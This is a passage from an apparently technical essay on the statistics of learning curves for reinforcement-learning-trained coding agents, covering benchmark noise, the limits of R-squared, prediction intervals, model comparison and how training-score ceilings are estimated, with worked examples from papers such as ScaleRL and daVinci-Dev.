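which is 0 for the straight line and 3 for the plateau. Its variance is six times that of a single score, because the middle score counts twice. With one run per checkpoint, the standard deviation of the bend is 3.7 points, more than the bend itself. Averaging four runs lowers it to 1.8, still too much to tell the two cases apart reliably. An 80% chance of detecting this complete stop would take about 12 runs per checkpoint, or 18,000 trajectories for the three. A gradual flattening would take many more.

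Random error can just as easily produce a false plateau, especially when the last two points are close together. Song and colleagues saw their curve level off over a stretch in which an agent still gaining five points per doubling would improve by only 1.6 points. With one run at each end, that agent's measured score would fail to rise about 23% of the time, and an agent that had stopped improving would appear to gain at least 1.6 points equally often.

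Random error makes the final comparison in Shen and colleagues' work hard to interpret. Increasing their training set from 16,000 to about 25,000 trajectories raised the average score over three seeds from 47.1% to 49.5%. They tested these two sets together with a third, which mixed two types of trajectory, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.23). They took this as evidence that mixing does little or no harm. The same reasoning would also mean that the extra 9,000 trajectories did nothing and the curve had reached a plateau, but elsewhere they write that the agent doesn't appear to have saturated. The 95% interval for the gain runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, so the data fit either a plateau or continued improvement.

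## What R-squared shows about a short learning curve

*daVinci-Dev* treats the strong log-linear fit of its learning curves, with an R-squared of about 0.90, as a sign that the model has not yet saturated. Fu and colleagues take correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 as a sign that log-linear scaling is a robust property of their training data. R-squared can't support either conclusion, because an agent that has already made 94% of its eventual progress can produce an R-squared of 0.97.

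### Computing R-squared

R-squared compares the errors around a fitted line with the errors around a flat line at the average score:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*Pᵢ* − *P̂ᵢ*)² / Σ(*Pᵢ* − *P̄*)²

*Pᵢ* is the measured pass rate at checkpoint *i*, *P̂ᵢ* is the fitted line's value there, and *P̄* is the average of the measured pass rates.

Suppose the invented agent from earlier scores 46%, 47%, 50% and 55% at 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps. The least-squares line rises by 3 points each time the number of steps doubles, from 45% to 54%. The average score is 49.5%.

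| Steps | Measured | Line | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 45 | 1 | 12.25 |
| 200 | 47 | 48 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 400 | 50 | 51 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 800 | 55 | 54 | 1 | 30.25 |
| Total | | | 4 | 49 |

So *R*² = 1 − 4/49 = 0.92.

Fu and colleagues report Pearson's *r* instead:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*Pᵢ* − *P̄*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² Σ(*Pᵢ* − *P̄*)²]

where *x* is the logarithm of the number of steps. In the example *r* is 0.96, the square root of 0.92. Squared, the four published correlations range from 0.78 to 0.94. At 0.78, the typical error around the line is still 47% as large as the typical error around a flat line, since √(1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.47.

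### How little a few points determine

A line through two points always has an R-squared of 1. For a line fitted to *n* points of pure noise, R-squared averages 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for three points and 0.2 for six. Neither paper's text gives the number of checkpoints in its fits, so the next calculation uses six points only as an illustration.

Because *r* can't exceed 1, its random error is lopsided when *r* is close to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method gets around this by converting *r* to

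*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

The error in *z* is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.882, *z* is 1.38. With six independent points, the standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.25 to 2.52. Converting back gives an *r* between about 0.25 and 0.99, or an R-squared between 0.06 and 0.97. The next table gives the intervals for the lowest and highest of the four correlations.

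| Independent points | Interval for *r* = 0.882 | Interval for *r* = 0.972 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.52 to 1.00 | 0.17 to 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

If each curve had six points, the two correlations would differ by less than one standard error, so the difference would not be evidence that one curve follows its line more closely than the other.

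The same few points also leave the slope uncertain, which matters more to a forecaster. The standard error of the slope, as a share of the slope itself, is

√[(1 − *R*²) / (*R*²(*n* − 2))]

With six data points and an R-squared of 0.90, the standard error of the slope is 17% of the slope. With so few data points, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, which is 46% of the slope. If the fitted line gains 5 points per doubling, the interval for the true gain runs from 2.7 to 7.3. At an R-squared of 0.78, it runs from 1.3 to 8.7.

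All of these calculations assume independent points, but the checkpoints of one run aren't independent. Each checkpoint includes all the training of the one before it, and they all share a random seed and usually attempt the same 500 tasks. The seed's effect on the scores may not show up in R-squared at all. If random error carries over from one checkpoint to the next, it drifts and is easy to mistake for part of the trend. Six checkpoints of one run therefore probably provide less evidence about the trend than six separate runs would.

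### A curve with a ceiling that looks like a line

More points would solve the problem of random error, but a high R-squared can mislead even when there is no random error at all. Suppose an agent's true pass rate after *S* steps is

*P* = 60*S*/(*S* + 100)

This curve is a log-sigmoid that starts at 0%, reaches 30% at 100 steps and has a ceiling of 60%. A team measures it without noise at six checkpoints and fits a log-linear trend.

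| Steps | True pass rate | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.0 | 22.7 | −2.7 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 30.1 | −0.1 |
| 200 | 40.0 | 37.6 | +2.4 |
| 400 | 48.0 | 45.0 | +3.0 |
| 800 | 53.3 | 52.5 | +0.9 |
| 1,600 | 56.5 | 59.9 | −3.4 |

The squared differences add up to 34.6 and the squared distances from the average add up to 1,002.9, so R-squared is 0.97. This is higher than the value in *daVinci-Dev* and all four values in Fu and colleagues' paper.

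The fitted line gains 7.4 points per doubling and crosses the 60% ceiling at about 1,615 steps, just after the last checkpoint. At 6,400 steps it predicts a pass rate of 75%, while the true rate is 59%. At the last checkpoint, the agent is only 3.5 points below the ceiling. The log-linear fit is strong, but a team that concluded from it that performance had not saturated would be almost entirely wrong.

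### Why nearly every rising curve scores well

R-squared measures how much better a sloping line fits than a flat one. If scores rise even roughly steadily, almost any sloping line fits much better than a flat one. So a high R-squared is good evidence that the pass rate rose during training, but poor evidence about the shape of the rise. The next table gives R-squared for log-linear fits to other invented curves, each with six checkpoints at successive doublings.

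| Shape | Scores | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump halfway, otherwise flat | 40, 40, 40, 55, 55, 55 | 0.77 |
| Growth in proportion to steps | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.82 |
| Steady gains, then none for two doublings | 40, 45, 50, 55, 55, 55 | 0.86 |
| Growth with the square root of steps | 10, 14.1, 20, 28.3, 40, 56.6 | 0.94 |

The agent that stopped improving after the fourth checkpoint has a higher R-squared than three of Fu and colleagues' four curves. The agent that learned everything in one jump has an R-squared within about 0.01 of the lowest of the four. With this spacing, any series of six scores that rises overall and never falls has an R-squared of at least 0.43. An agent that makes no progress until the last checkpoint has the lowest R-squared.

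Fu and colleagues argue that uniformly high correlations across two model sizes and two scaffolds make an artifact of one setup unlikely. The correlations do make it unlikely that the rise itself is an artifact, but they add little evidence that the trend is log-linear, because four curves of any of these shapes would also give high correlations.

R-squared also depends on how much of the horizontal axis the checkpoints cover. If the trend really is log-linear, then with many points

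*R*² ≈ *b*²*V* / (*b*²*V* + *σ*²)

where *b* is the gain per doubling, *V* is the variance of log₂(*S*) across the checkpoints, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the random error in each score. Take a gain of 3 points per doubling and a *σ* of 1.5 points, the median for a single run of SWE-bench Verified. Six checkpoints spread over five doublings give about 0.92. Six checkpoints between steps 199 and 544, the two steps at which Fu and colleagues compare their OpenHands models, give about 0.50. (With so few points the line also follows some of the noise, so typical values are somewhat higher.) The agent, the trend and the measurement error are the same in both cases.

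A team can therefore raise its R-squared by including earlier checkpoints, even though those are little evidence of whether progress will continue, or by averaging more runs of the benchmark at each checkpoint. *daVinci-Dev* averaged four runs and Fu and colleagues averaged two, so a difference between 0.90 and 0.80 doesn't show which project's agents followed the logarithm of training more closely. With ordinary measurement noise, an agent on a perfect log-linear trend can easily have a lower R-squared than the agent with the 60% ceiling.

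### Anscombe's four data sets

Statisticians have taught this lesson since 1973, when Francis Anscombe published four small data sets with almost identical summary statistics. Each has 11 points, a correlation of 0.816 (an R-squared of 0.67) and the fitted line *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. Anscombe wanted to counter the belief, as quoted in Scientific American, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough".

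Only one of the sets is an ordinary scatter around a line. Another follows a parabola almost exactly. In the values reprinted by the website Futility Closet (2021), its *y* rises from 3.10 at *x* = 4 to 9.26 at *x* = 11, then falls to 8.10 at *x* = 14. At *x* = 18, the fitted line gives 12, while the parabola gives 3.

In another set, ten points lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, but one outlier raises the fitted slope to 0.5 and lowers R-squared to 0.67. The fit looks mediocre even though a straight line is the right form. In the remaining set, ten points share the same *x*, and a single distant point creates the whole correlation.

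A milder version of that last problem can arise on a logarithmic axis. If a team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to 6,000, the first doubling contains two checkpoints and the last contains four. The checkpoint at 1,000 steps therefore sits well apart from the rest and has the most influence on the fitted line, even though it is the furthest from the forecast. Raising its score by one point would raise the line at that step by 0.71 points, while the same change at 6,000 steps would raise the line there by only 0.39.

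### Looking at the residuals

The residuals are the differences between the measured scores and the line. If the trend is log-linear, their signs should follow no pattern. In the example with the 60% ceiling, they are −2.7, −0.1, +2.4, +3.0, +0.9 and −3.4, which form an arch with both ends below the line and the middle above it. An arch means the curve is flattening relative to the line, and a trough means it is getting steeper.

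For six checkpoints at equal distances on the logarithmic axis, one number measures the bend:

*C* = 5*P*₁ − *P*₂ − 4*P*₃ − 4*P*₄ − *P*₅ + 5*P*₆

*C* is zero for any log-linear trend and negative for a flattening curve. If the errors in the scores are independent, the standard error of *C* is √84 ≈ 9.2 times that of a single score. In the example, *C* = −53. With a standard error of 1.5 points per score, the standard error of *C* is 13.7, so *C* is 3.9 standard errors below zero. The team could have detected this bend with one benchmark run per checkpoint, using the same six scores that gave an R-squared of 0.97.

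Weaker bends are harder to detect. An agent that gains 3 points per doubling for three doublings and then nothing for the next two has *C* = −27, about two standard errors from zero. A test at the usual threshold would miss that plateau half the time. Averaging four runs per checkpoint halves the standard error and makes a miss unlikely.

This check needs at least five or six points. With three equally spaced points, the residuals are always in the proportion 1 : −2 : 1, so they form an arch or a trough whatever the true shape. The team also needs to know the size of the random error. If it estimates the error from scatter around a fitted curve, having few points makes the estimate imprecise. To be statistically significant, the bend must then exceed 3.2 standard errors with six points and 12.7 with four. Repeating the benchmark on the same checkpoint gives a separate estimate of the random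 variation between attempts, which makes even a short curve more informative.

### The prediction interval

A forecast from a fitted line should come with a range for the score that the team would actually measure. For a new checkpoint at *x*₀ on the logarithmic axis, the range is

*P̂*₀ ± *t* *s* √[1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²]

where *P̂*₀ is the line's prediction and *s* = √[Σ(*Pᵢ* − *P̂ᵢ*)²/(*n* − 2)] is the typical residual. The multiplier *t* depends on the number of points. For a 95% interval it is 12.7 with three points, 4.30 with four, 2.78 with six and 2.05 with 30. The 1 under the root stands for the random error in the new score itself. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, so far from the data the interval widens roughly in proportion to that distance.

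A line fitted to the four scores of 46%, 47%, 50% and 55% has an R-squared of 0.92. It predicts 57% at 1,600 steps, double the last measured step count, with a 95% interval of 47% to 67%. At 8,000 steps, ten times that count, it predicts 64%, with an interval of 49% to 79%.

The next table gives the margin on either side of the prediction when *s* is 1.5 points and the checkpoints are spread evenly over five doublings.

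| Checkpoints | One doubling ahead | Tenfold ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±29.0 | ±38.3 |
| 4 | ±9.4 | ±12.4 |
| 6 | ±5.7 | ±7.3 |
| 12 | ±4.1 | ±5.0 |
| 30 | ±3.4 | ±3.8 |

If an agent gains 3 points per doubling, the expected gain from the next doubling is smaller than every margin in the middle column. Even with 30 checkpoints, the team couldn't rule out a measured score no higher than the line's value at the end of the current run. The tenfold forecast is easier to distinguish from no progress because the expected gain is 10 points. The margins shrink mostly over the first dozen checkpoints, after which error in the new score accounts for most of the margin.

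The formula assumes the curve is log-linear, so its interval can be badly wrong when the curve isn't. For the agent with the 60% ceiling, the line predicts 67% at 3,200 steps, with an interval from 56% to 78%, and the true value of 58% is just inside. At 6,400 steps the interval runs from 62% to 87%, and the true value of 59% is outside. The interval reflects only how far random scatter could move the line, so it doesn't account for the ceiling.

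### Comparing the line with a rival curve

To test the form itself, a team can fit another curve to the same points and see which fits better. A curve with more adjustable constants has an advantage, since it can follow more of the noise. A common correction is Akaike's information criterion, in the version for small samples:

AICc = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and *k* is the number of fitted constants, including the size of the noise. *k* is 3 for a log-linear trend and 4 for a log-sigmoid whose starting pass rate is known. The curve with the lower AICc is preferred.

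With six points, the penalty terms come to 18 for the line and 48 for the log-sigmoid. The criterion therefore favors the log-sigmoid only if its sum of squared residuals is more than about 150 times smaller than the line's. With 12 points the required factor drops to about 1.5, and with 20 points to about 1.2. If the team also has to fit the starting pass rate, the criterion can't be computed from six points because the formula divides by zero.

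On a short curve, the criterion may favour the line only because it penalises extra parameters. Suppose the team measures the agent with the 60% ceiling at the same six checkpoints, with a random error of 1.5 points. The log-sigmoid's sum of squared residuals would typically be six or seven times smaller than the line's, and the criterion would still favour the line.

When there are few points, it is fairer to compare the line with a curve that has the same number of constants, such as *P* = *AS*/(*S* + *h*), where *A* is the ceiling and *h* is the number of steps to reach half of it. The penalties are then equal, so only the residuals matter. In the same example, this curve's sum of squared residuals would typically be about a fifth of the line's, so the comparison would favor the curve. But it is less flexible than the log-sigmoid, so a worse fit than the line's would not rule out a ceiling.

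Curves with ceilings are also harder to fit. One calculation finds the best straight line, but fitting a log-sigmoid requires a search from a starting guess, and different guesses can lead to different fits. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, found the same difficulty with a five-constant power law for loss. On their own models, starting from the single best of 4,500 guesses gave a law close to the one published by Hoffmann and colleagues, while running the search from all 4,500 gave the law that differed most from the published one. They recommend fitting fewer constants at a time.

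No statistical criterion can distinguish curves that agree across the whole range the team has measured, such as the earlier log-sigmoids with ceilings of 70% and 100%. The team would need measurements after more training steps, because adding checkpoints within the same range wouldn't help.

### Leaving out the last points

The most direct check on a forecast is to make one whose answer is already known. The team fits the line to the early checkpoints only, predicts the later ones and compares the predictions with the measured scores. With *m* points left out, the typical error is

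√[(1/*m*) Σ(*Pⱼ* − *P̂ⱼ*)²]

where the sum covers only the points left out.

The first four scores for the agent with the 60% ceiling are 20%, 30%, 40% and 48%. A line fitted to them has an R-squared of 0.997, higher than the full curve's. It predicts 58.0% at 800 steps and 67.4% at 1,600, but the true values are 53.3% and 56.5%, so the typical error is 8.4 points. Predicting 48% at both points would have given a smaller typical error of 7.1 points.

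That comparison with a forecast of no change is worth making routinely, because small errors on the points left out mean little if the scores barely changed there. If a line predicts a gain of 3 points and the measured gain is 1, the error is only 2 points, but the predicted gain is three times the real one.

This check needs at least about seven or eight checkpoints, five or more for the fit and two or three to predict. The range the held-out checkpoints cover matters more than their number. To forecast two more doublings, the team should hold out checkpoints that cover about two doublings. If a run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to 6,000, leaving out the last one tests extrapolation only from 5,000 to 6,000 steps, about a quarter of a doubling. In a single run, the falling learning rate can also raise the last checkpoints' scores, so a flattening curve can pass the check. Separate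 finished runs give a cleaner result.

### What papers report about their fits

Weak reporting of fits is common beyond coding agents. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, mostly for language models, and found that 45 expressed the trend as a formula but only 28 described how they had fitted it. Many didn't state how many points went into each fit. Those that did used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. A majority reported no meaningful validation. The others mostly tested their laws by extrapolating to larger models, while a few gave confidence intervals or measures of fit. The survey also found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate.

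The choice of points can determine the result of a fit. Li and colleagues refitted a law for choosing how many tokens to train on per model weight. The recommended number for large computing budgets was below 18 when they included only models trained on at most 18 tokens per weight, and above 22 when they included only models trained on at least 22. Leaving out their largest models also changed the recommendation considerably. Using checkpoints from the middle of runs only sometimes made the fits more stable.

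Several of the surveyed papers dropped early checkpoints, their smallest models or outliers before fitting. This can be reasonable, because an agent's first checkpoints may mostly reflect learning to issue valid commands, which progresses differently from learning to fix bugs. But removing the one outlier from Anscombe's third data set raises its R-squared from 0.67 to nearly 1, so readers need to know which points a team removed and why.

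Li and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the form of the scaling law, the training runs, the checkpoints and the fitting method. The last question is how the team judged the law to be correct, with extrapolation, confidence intervals and goodness of fit as possible answers. In their own sample answers, they say they only compared their laws with published ones.

By these standards, the two daVinci papers describe their training well but not their fits. Both give the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the number of benchmark runs they averaged. Neither paper's text gives the number of checkpoints, the slope of the line, a forecast interval, a comparison with a curve that levels off, or a test on points left out of the fit. Listing the training step and score for each checkpoint would let readers run most of these checks themselves, and would require no further training or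 testing. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 17 released their scores or their checkpoints.

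## What saturation means and how a ceiling is estimated

A training curve can stop rising because the model already solves every solvable task in the benchmark, because the training recipe has reached its ceiling, or because the useful data have run out. A team may also stop training while the curve is still rising, because further gains would cost more than they are worth. Papers use "saturation" for all four situations, although the right response could be a harder benchmark, a different recipe, new data or no further training.

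### Tasks, recipes, data and money

A team can check whether a benchmark still has solvable tasks left for its agent by counting how many of the tasks the agent failed have been solved by other agents. The 72B model in *daVinci-Dev* scored 54.9% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of mid-training, while Verdent's agent solved 76.1%. At least 106 tasks were therefore solvable but unsolved by the 72B model, so its score wasn't limited by a lack of solvable tasks.

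*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a different definition, designed for comparing finished models. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level anyone has reached. If they are indistinguishable at lower scores, it calls this stagnation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for that paper's saturation index as exp(−*R*²), where *R* reflects how far apart the top five scores are relative to their uncertainty. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the original study had high or very high saturation. A benchmark can be saturated in this sense for the leading models while a smaller model in training still has much room to improve.

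A model's score can plateau because few unsolved tasks remain, even while RL is still improving the model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then applied RL to chess puzzles. The larger models soon approached a plateau on the easiest puzzles, but most models were still improving on harder ones. A team that tested only on easy puzzles could have wrongly concluded that RL had stopped working.

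A recipe reaches its ceiling when much more training of the same kind does not raise the score, even though the benchmark still has solvable tasks. The test is to double the length of the run at least once or twice, then change the recipe and see whether the score rises again. The fine-tuned agent from Song and colleagues may be an example, since its curve seemed to flatten at 57.8% and RL then raised the score to 61.4%.

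Data can run out even when the training set is large. In RL, a task teaches the agent something only if some attempts pass and others fail. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* and makes *n* attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If an agent solves a task half the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. This falls to 34% at a 95% success rate and 8% at a 99% success rate. The figures are the same for success rates of 5% and 1%, respectively. If a coding team has 2,000 repository tasks, and its agent now nearly always solves 1,200 of them and nearly always fails 600, most of each batch is wasted.

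To test whether the agent has learned all it can from the old tasks, the team can continue training one copy on them and another on new tasks of the same kind, for the same number of steps. If only the second copy improves, the agent had exhausted the old tasks. Changing the kind of data can move the ceiling, as Szot and colleagues found when they varied the number of simulated apps.

The cost limit is a matter of arithmetic, and it can arrive while the trend is still perfectly log-linear. If *b* is the gain per tenfold increase in steps, *v* is what a percentage point is worth to the team and *c* is the cost of a step, further training stops paying for itself at

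*S* = *bv* / (*c* ln 10)

The hypothetical agent from earlier gains 10 points per tenfold increase in steps. If a point is worth $10,000 and a step costs $20, its team should stop at about 2,170 steps. The training curve does not change shape at that step, and a team that values a point twice as highly should train for twice as many steps.

### Why "not saturated" needs a logarithmic axis

Each step on a log-linear trend adds less than the step before, so the curve appears to level off when plotted on a linear axis. The hypothetical agent gains 20 points between steps 100 and 10,000, and 17 of them come by about step 5,000. Falling gains per step are not enough to show saturation, because every log-linear curve has them from the start.

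When a team shows a log-linear curve and says the agent hasn't saturated, the claim can only mean that the curve doesn't bend downward on a logarithmic axis, so each doubling of training still adds about as much as the last. This is evidence that no limit on tasks, recipe or data has visibly slowed the agent yet, but it doesn't show that another doubling is worth buying, because each doubling costs twice as much as the last.

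### The constants in a log-sigmoid curve

With computing time in place of training steps, the log-sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted is

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the pass rate as a fraction and *C* is the computing time in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

A team can measure the starting pass rate *R*₀ directly, so the fit has to find only the other three constants.

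For the team's main recipe the ceiling *A* was 0.61, so even unlimited training would leave about 39% of attempts failing.

The midpoint *C*mid was 2,542 GPU-hours for the same recipe. On a logarithmic axis, the curve starts to bend downward at that point, where half of the total gain, *A* − *R*₀, remains.

The main recipe has a steepness *B* of 1.92, so the model makes 21% of its total gain by half the midpoint, 79% by twice the midpoint and 93% by four times the midpoint. If *B* were 1, these shares would be 33%, 67% and 80%, so the rise would start earlier and finish much later.

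Partway through training, a recipe with an early midpoint can look better than one with a higher ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on the model's responses from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645 and the midpoint from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272. By these fits, the model with short responses had made 79% of its gain at 5,000 GPU-hours and the model with long responses only 18%, so a comparison at that point would have favored the recipe with the lower ceiling.

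### The ScaleRL experiments

The team named its recipe ScaleRL and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study. Most runs trained a model with eight billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The team kept another 1,000 problems out of training, and the model attempted each of them 16 times after every 100 steps, so each point on the curve is based on 16,000 attempts. Each point for the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified is based on 500 to 2,000.

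Khatri and colleagues first compared individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, training the stable ones for longer. They combined the best choices, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each of these runs and checked it against the rest. The longest run used a larger batch of 2,048 attempts. They fitted its curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later scores closely followed the prediction. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the scores up to 45,000.

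These are real extrapolation tests, and few RL studies have run any at this scale. But the long run was already well past its bend when the forecast began. Its fitted midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours and its steepness 1.70, so the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and should have made 98% by 100,000. With a ceiling of 0.645, the predicted rise over the second half of the run was at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate, and a forecast of no change would have missed by no more than that. The result shows that a team can predict where a flattening curve will settle, but not that it can predict the ceiling of a curve that is still straight.

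Ceilings differed between recipes, and the single change with the largest effect was to numerical precision. In this kind of RL, one program generates the model's attempts and another updates its weights, and rounding gives the two programs slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches can distort training. When the team computed the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The 0.52 estimate is less certain because it comes from a much shorter run, and the recipe without the fix became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

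Khatri and colleagues write in their conference slides, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. When they removed the precision fix from the finished recipe, the eight-billion-weight model reached almost the same ceiling, while Scout did worse. So a change that adds nine points in one recipe may not add nine points in another.

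Two of the changes that raised the ceiling affected which data the model trained on. One excluded problems from an update if their 16 attempts had all passed or all failed. The other permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. A ceiling that seems to come from the algorithm can therefore be partly due to a shortage of useful data. The study didn't vary the training set much, and Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) lists the effect of different data as a question the study leaves open. The article argues that a simple round of fine-tuning already lets models of this size solve most problems of this kind, so a shortage of harder problems may soon limit open projects.

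The ceiling also depends on which test the team uses. With smaller batches, the model's scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while its pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so they produce a smooth curve but cover a narrow range of tasks.

In one run, Khatri and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with programming problems, which they checked with unit tests. The fitted ceiling for programming was 0.615, and the steepness was 1.09, compared with 2.05 for mathematics. The programming curve therefore bends more gradually, and locating its ceiling would take a longer run. The programming problems were self-contained, and the model answered each in one response. The team left agents that work through many turns to future research.

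### The same run with three different ceilings

The study's team fitted both a log-sigmoid and a power law, *R* = *A* − *D*/*C*^*B*, to its longest run. Both curves have a ceiling *A*, and they are nearly identical far past the sigmoid's midpoint.

| Curve | GPU-hours used in the fit | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
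| Log-sigmoid | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 |

The run leveled off near 0.65. The first power law predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but fitting the curve without a small early part of the run would have lowered that forecast by 26 percentage points.

The shapes of the curves explain the error. On a logarithmic axis, this power law is steepest at its left end and flattens from there, while the real run sped up until its midpoint at about 11,000 GPU-hours and then slowed down. The power law can't speed up, so its best fit to the whole period is a nearly straight line, which implies a very high ceiling. It gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, when there was little left to forecast.

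The log-sigmoid was far more stable, but the team searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so the fit could not have returned 1.0. This probably made no difference here, since the estimated ceiling of 0.645 is well inside that range. For a run whose curve had not yet begun to level off, the best fit could lie at the edge of the range, and the reported ceiling would then be the limit the team had set.

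The team also repeated a shorter version of the run three times. The fitted ceiling varied by up to ±0.015, and the team adopted 0.02 as its margin of error. Coding agents would probably need a wider margin because their curves have fewer and noisier points.

### Why early points can't locate a ceiling

Long before the midpoint, *C*mid/*C* is large, so the 1 in the log-sigmoid's denominator hardly matters. The curve is then approximately

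*R* ≈ *R*₀ + *K* *C*^*B*, where *K* = (*A* − *R*₀) / *C*mid^*B*

The ceiling and the midpoint enter only through *K*. Doubling the total gain and multiplying the midpoint by 2^(1/*B*) leaves *K* unchanged, so the early curve stays nearly the same. In statistical terms, the ceiling isn't identifiable, because we can estimate *K* from the data but not the ceiling and the midpoint separately.

Suppose two agents both start at 10% and improve with a steepness of 1, but one has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 steps, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 2,000 steps.

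| Steps | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| 500 | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| 10,000 | 46.4 | 76.7 |

At 200 steps the agents differ by 0.6 points, well below the typical 1.5-point variation between repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified. At 500 steps the gap is large enough to measure, but a fitting program can still close much of it by adjusting the curve's steepness. By 10,000 steps the agents are 30 points apart.

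The straight middle of the curve has the same problem. In their chess study, Shen and colleagues derive the slope of a log-sigmoid at any point:

slope per tenfold increase = *B* ln(10) × (*R* − *R*₀)(*A* − *R*) / (*A* − *R*₀)

Suppose a coding agent has climbed from 30% to 55% and is gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in steps. A ceiling of 70% with a steepness of 0.46 and a ceiling of 100% with a steepness of 0.27 both give that slope. Shen and colleagues found that most of their runs were too short to determine a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines instead. They could fit the full curve only for their models with 20 million weights.

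More checkpoints from the same early stretch don't improve the estimate of the ceiling much. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) finds that a fit to points before the midpoint may fail completely or give very wide error ranges, and that a few points spread across the whole curve are better than many at one end. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct a family of S-shaped curves that are identical until each reaches half of its own ceiling, so even infinitely many exact measurements below that point couldn't distinguish them.

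Their paper is about S-curves over time, such as those of epidemics and the spread of new technologies, but a log-sigmoid is the same curve with the logarithm of training in place of time. In one of their simulations, two epidemics each spread through a small group and a large one. In the first epidemic, 80% of the large group is immune. In the second, nobody in the large group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious instead of one. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Early data on a new technology can mislead in a similar way because they come only from the first users, who may behave differently from later ones. A coding agent's early progress might come mostly from bugs with one-line fixes. We could then infer almost nothing from its curve about how many multi-file bugs it will eventually learn to fix.

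Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits also often place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, wherever the true ceiling lies. Forecasters who fitted such curves to oil production kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. For an agent that has gained 20 points so far, a fit might place the ceiling 20 points higher simply because the data stop at its current score.

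Knowing the growth rate from other runs can improve the estimate of the ceiling. In another of their simulations, with five noisy points from before the midpoint and a true ceiling of 1, the average estimate over 500 repetitions was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Single estimates were much less reliable. A team training a coding agent might learn the growth rate from earlier runs of a similar recipe that did level off, but it would have to assume that the new run has the same rate.

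### Agents that improve while they work

The most precise log-sigmoid fit for agents has hours spent on a task on its horizontal axis, not training steps. It comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a July paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, which tested five already trained models on 134 long tasks in software engineering, science, mathematics and other fields. Each agent worked on each task three times, for 12 hours each time, and could submit its work for feedback along the way. The models' weights never changed, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of more training.

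The vertical axis shows the best score so far, averaged over all the tasks. A log-sigmoid fitted these averages with a mean R-squared of 0.998, but many individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps. The averages are smooth because they combine hundreds of runs and a best-so-far score can never fall. The fit therefore describes the benchmark as a whole, and one agent's progress on one task can be quite different.

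Such a high R-squared doesn't show which curve is correct. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line against the logarithm of time had a typical error of 0.72 points, though it had one fewer constant to adjust. The paper acknowledges that the choice among the S-curves "cannot rest on fit".

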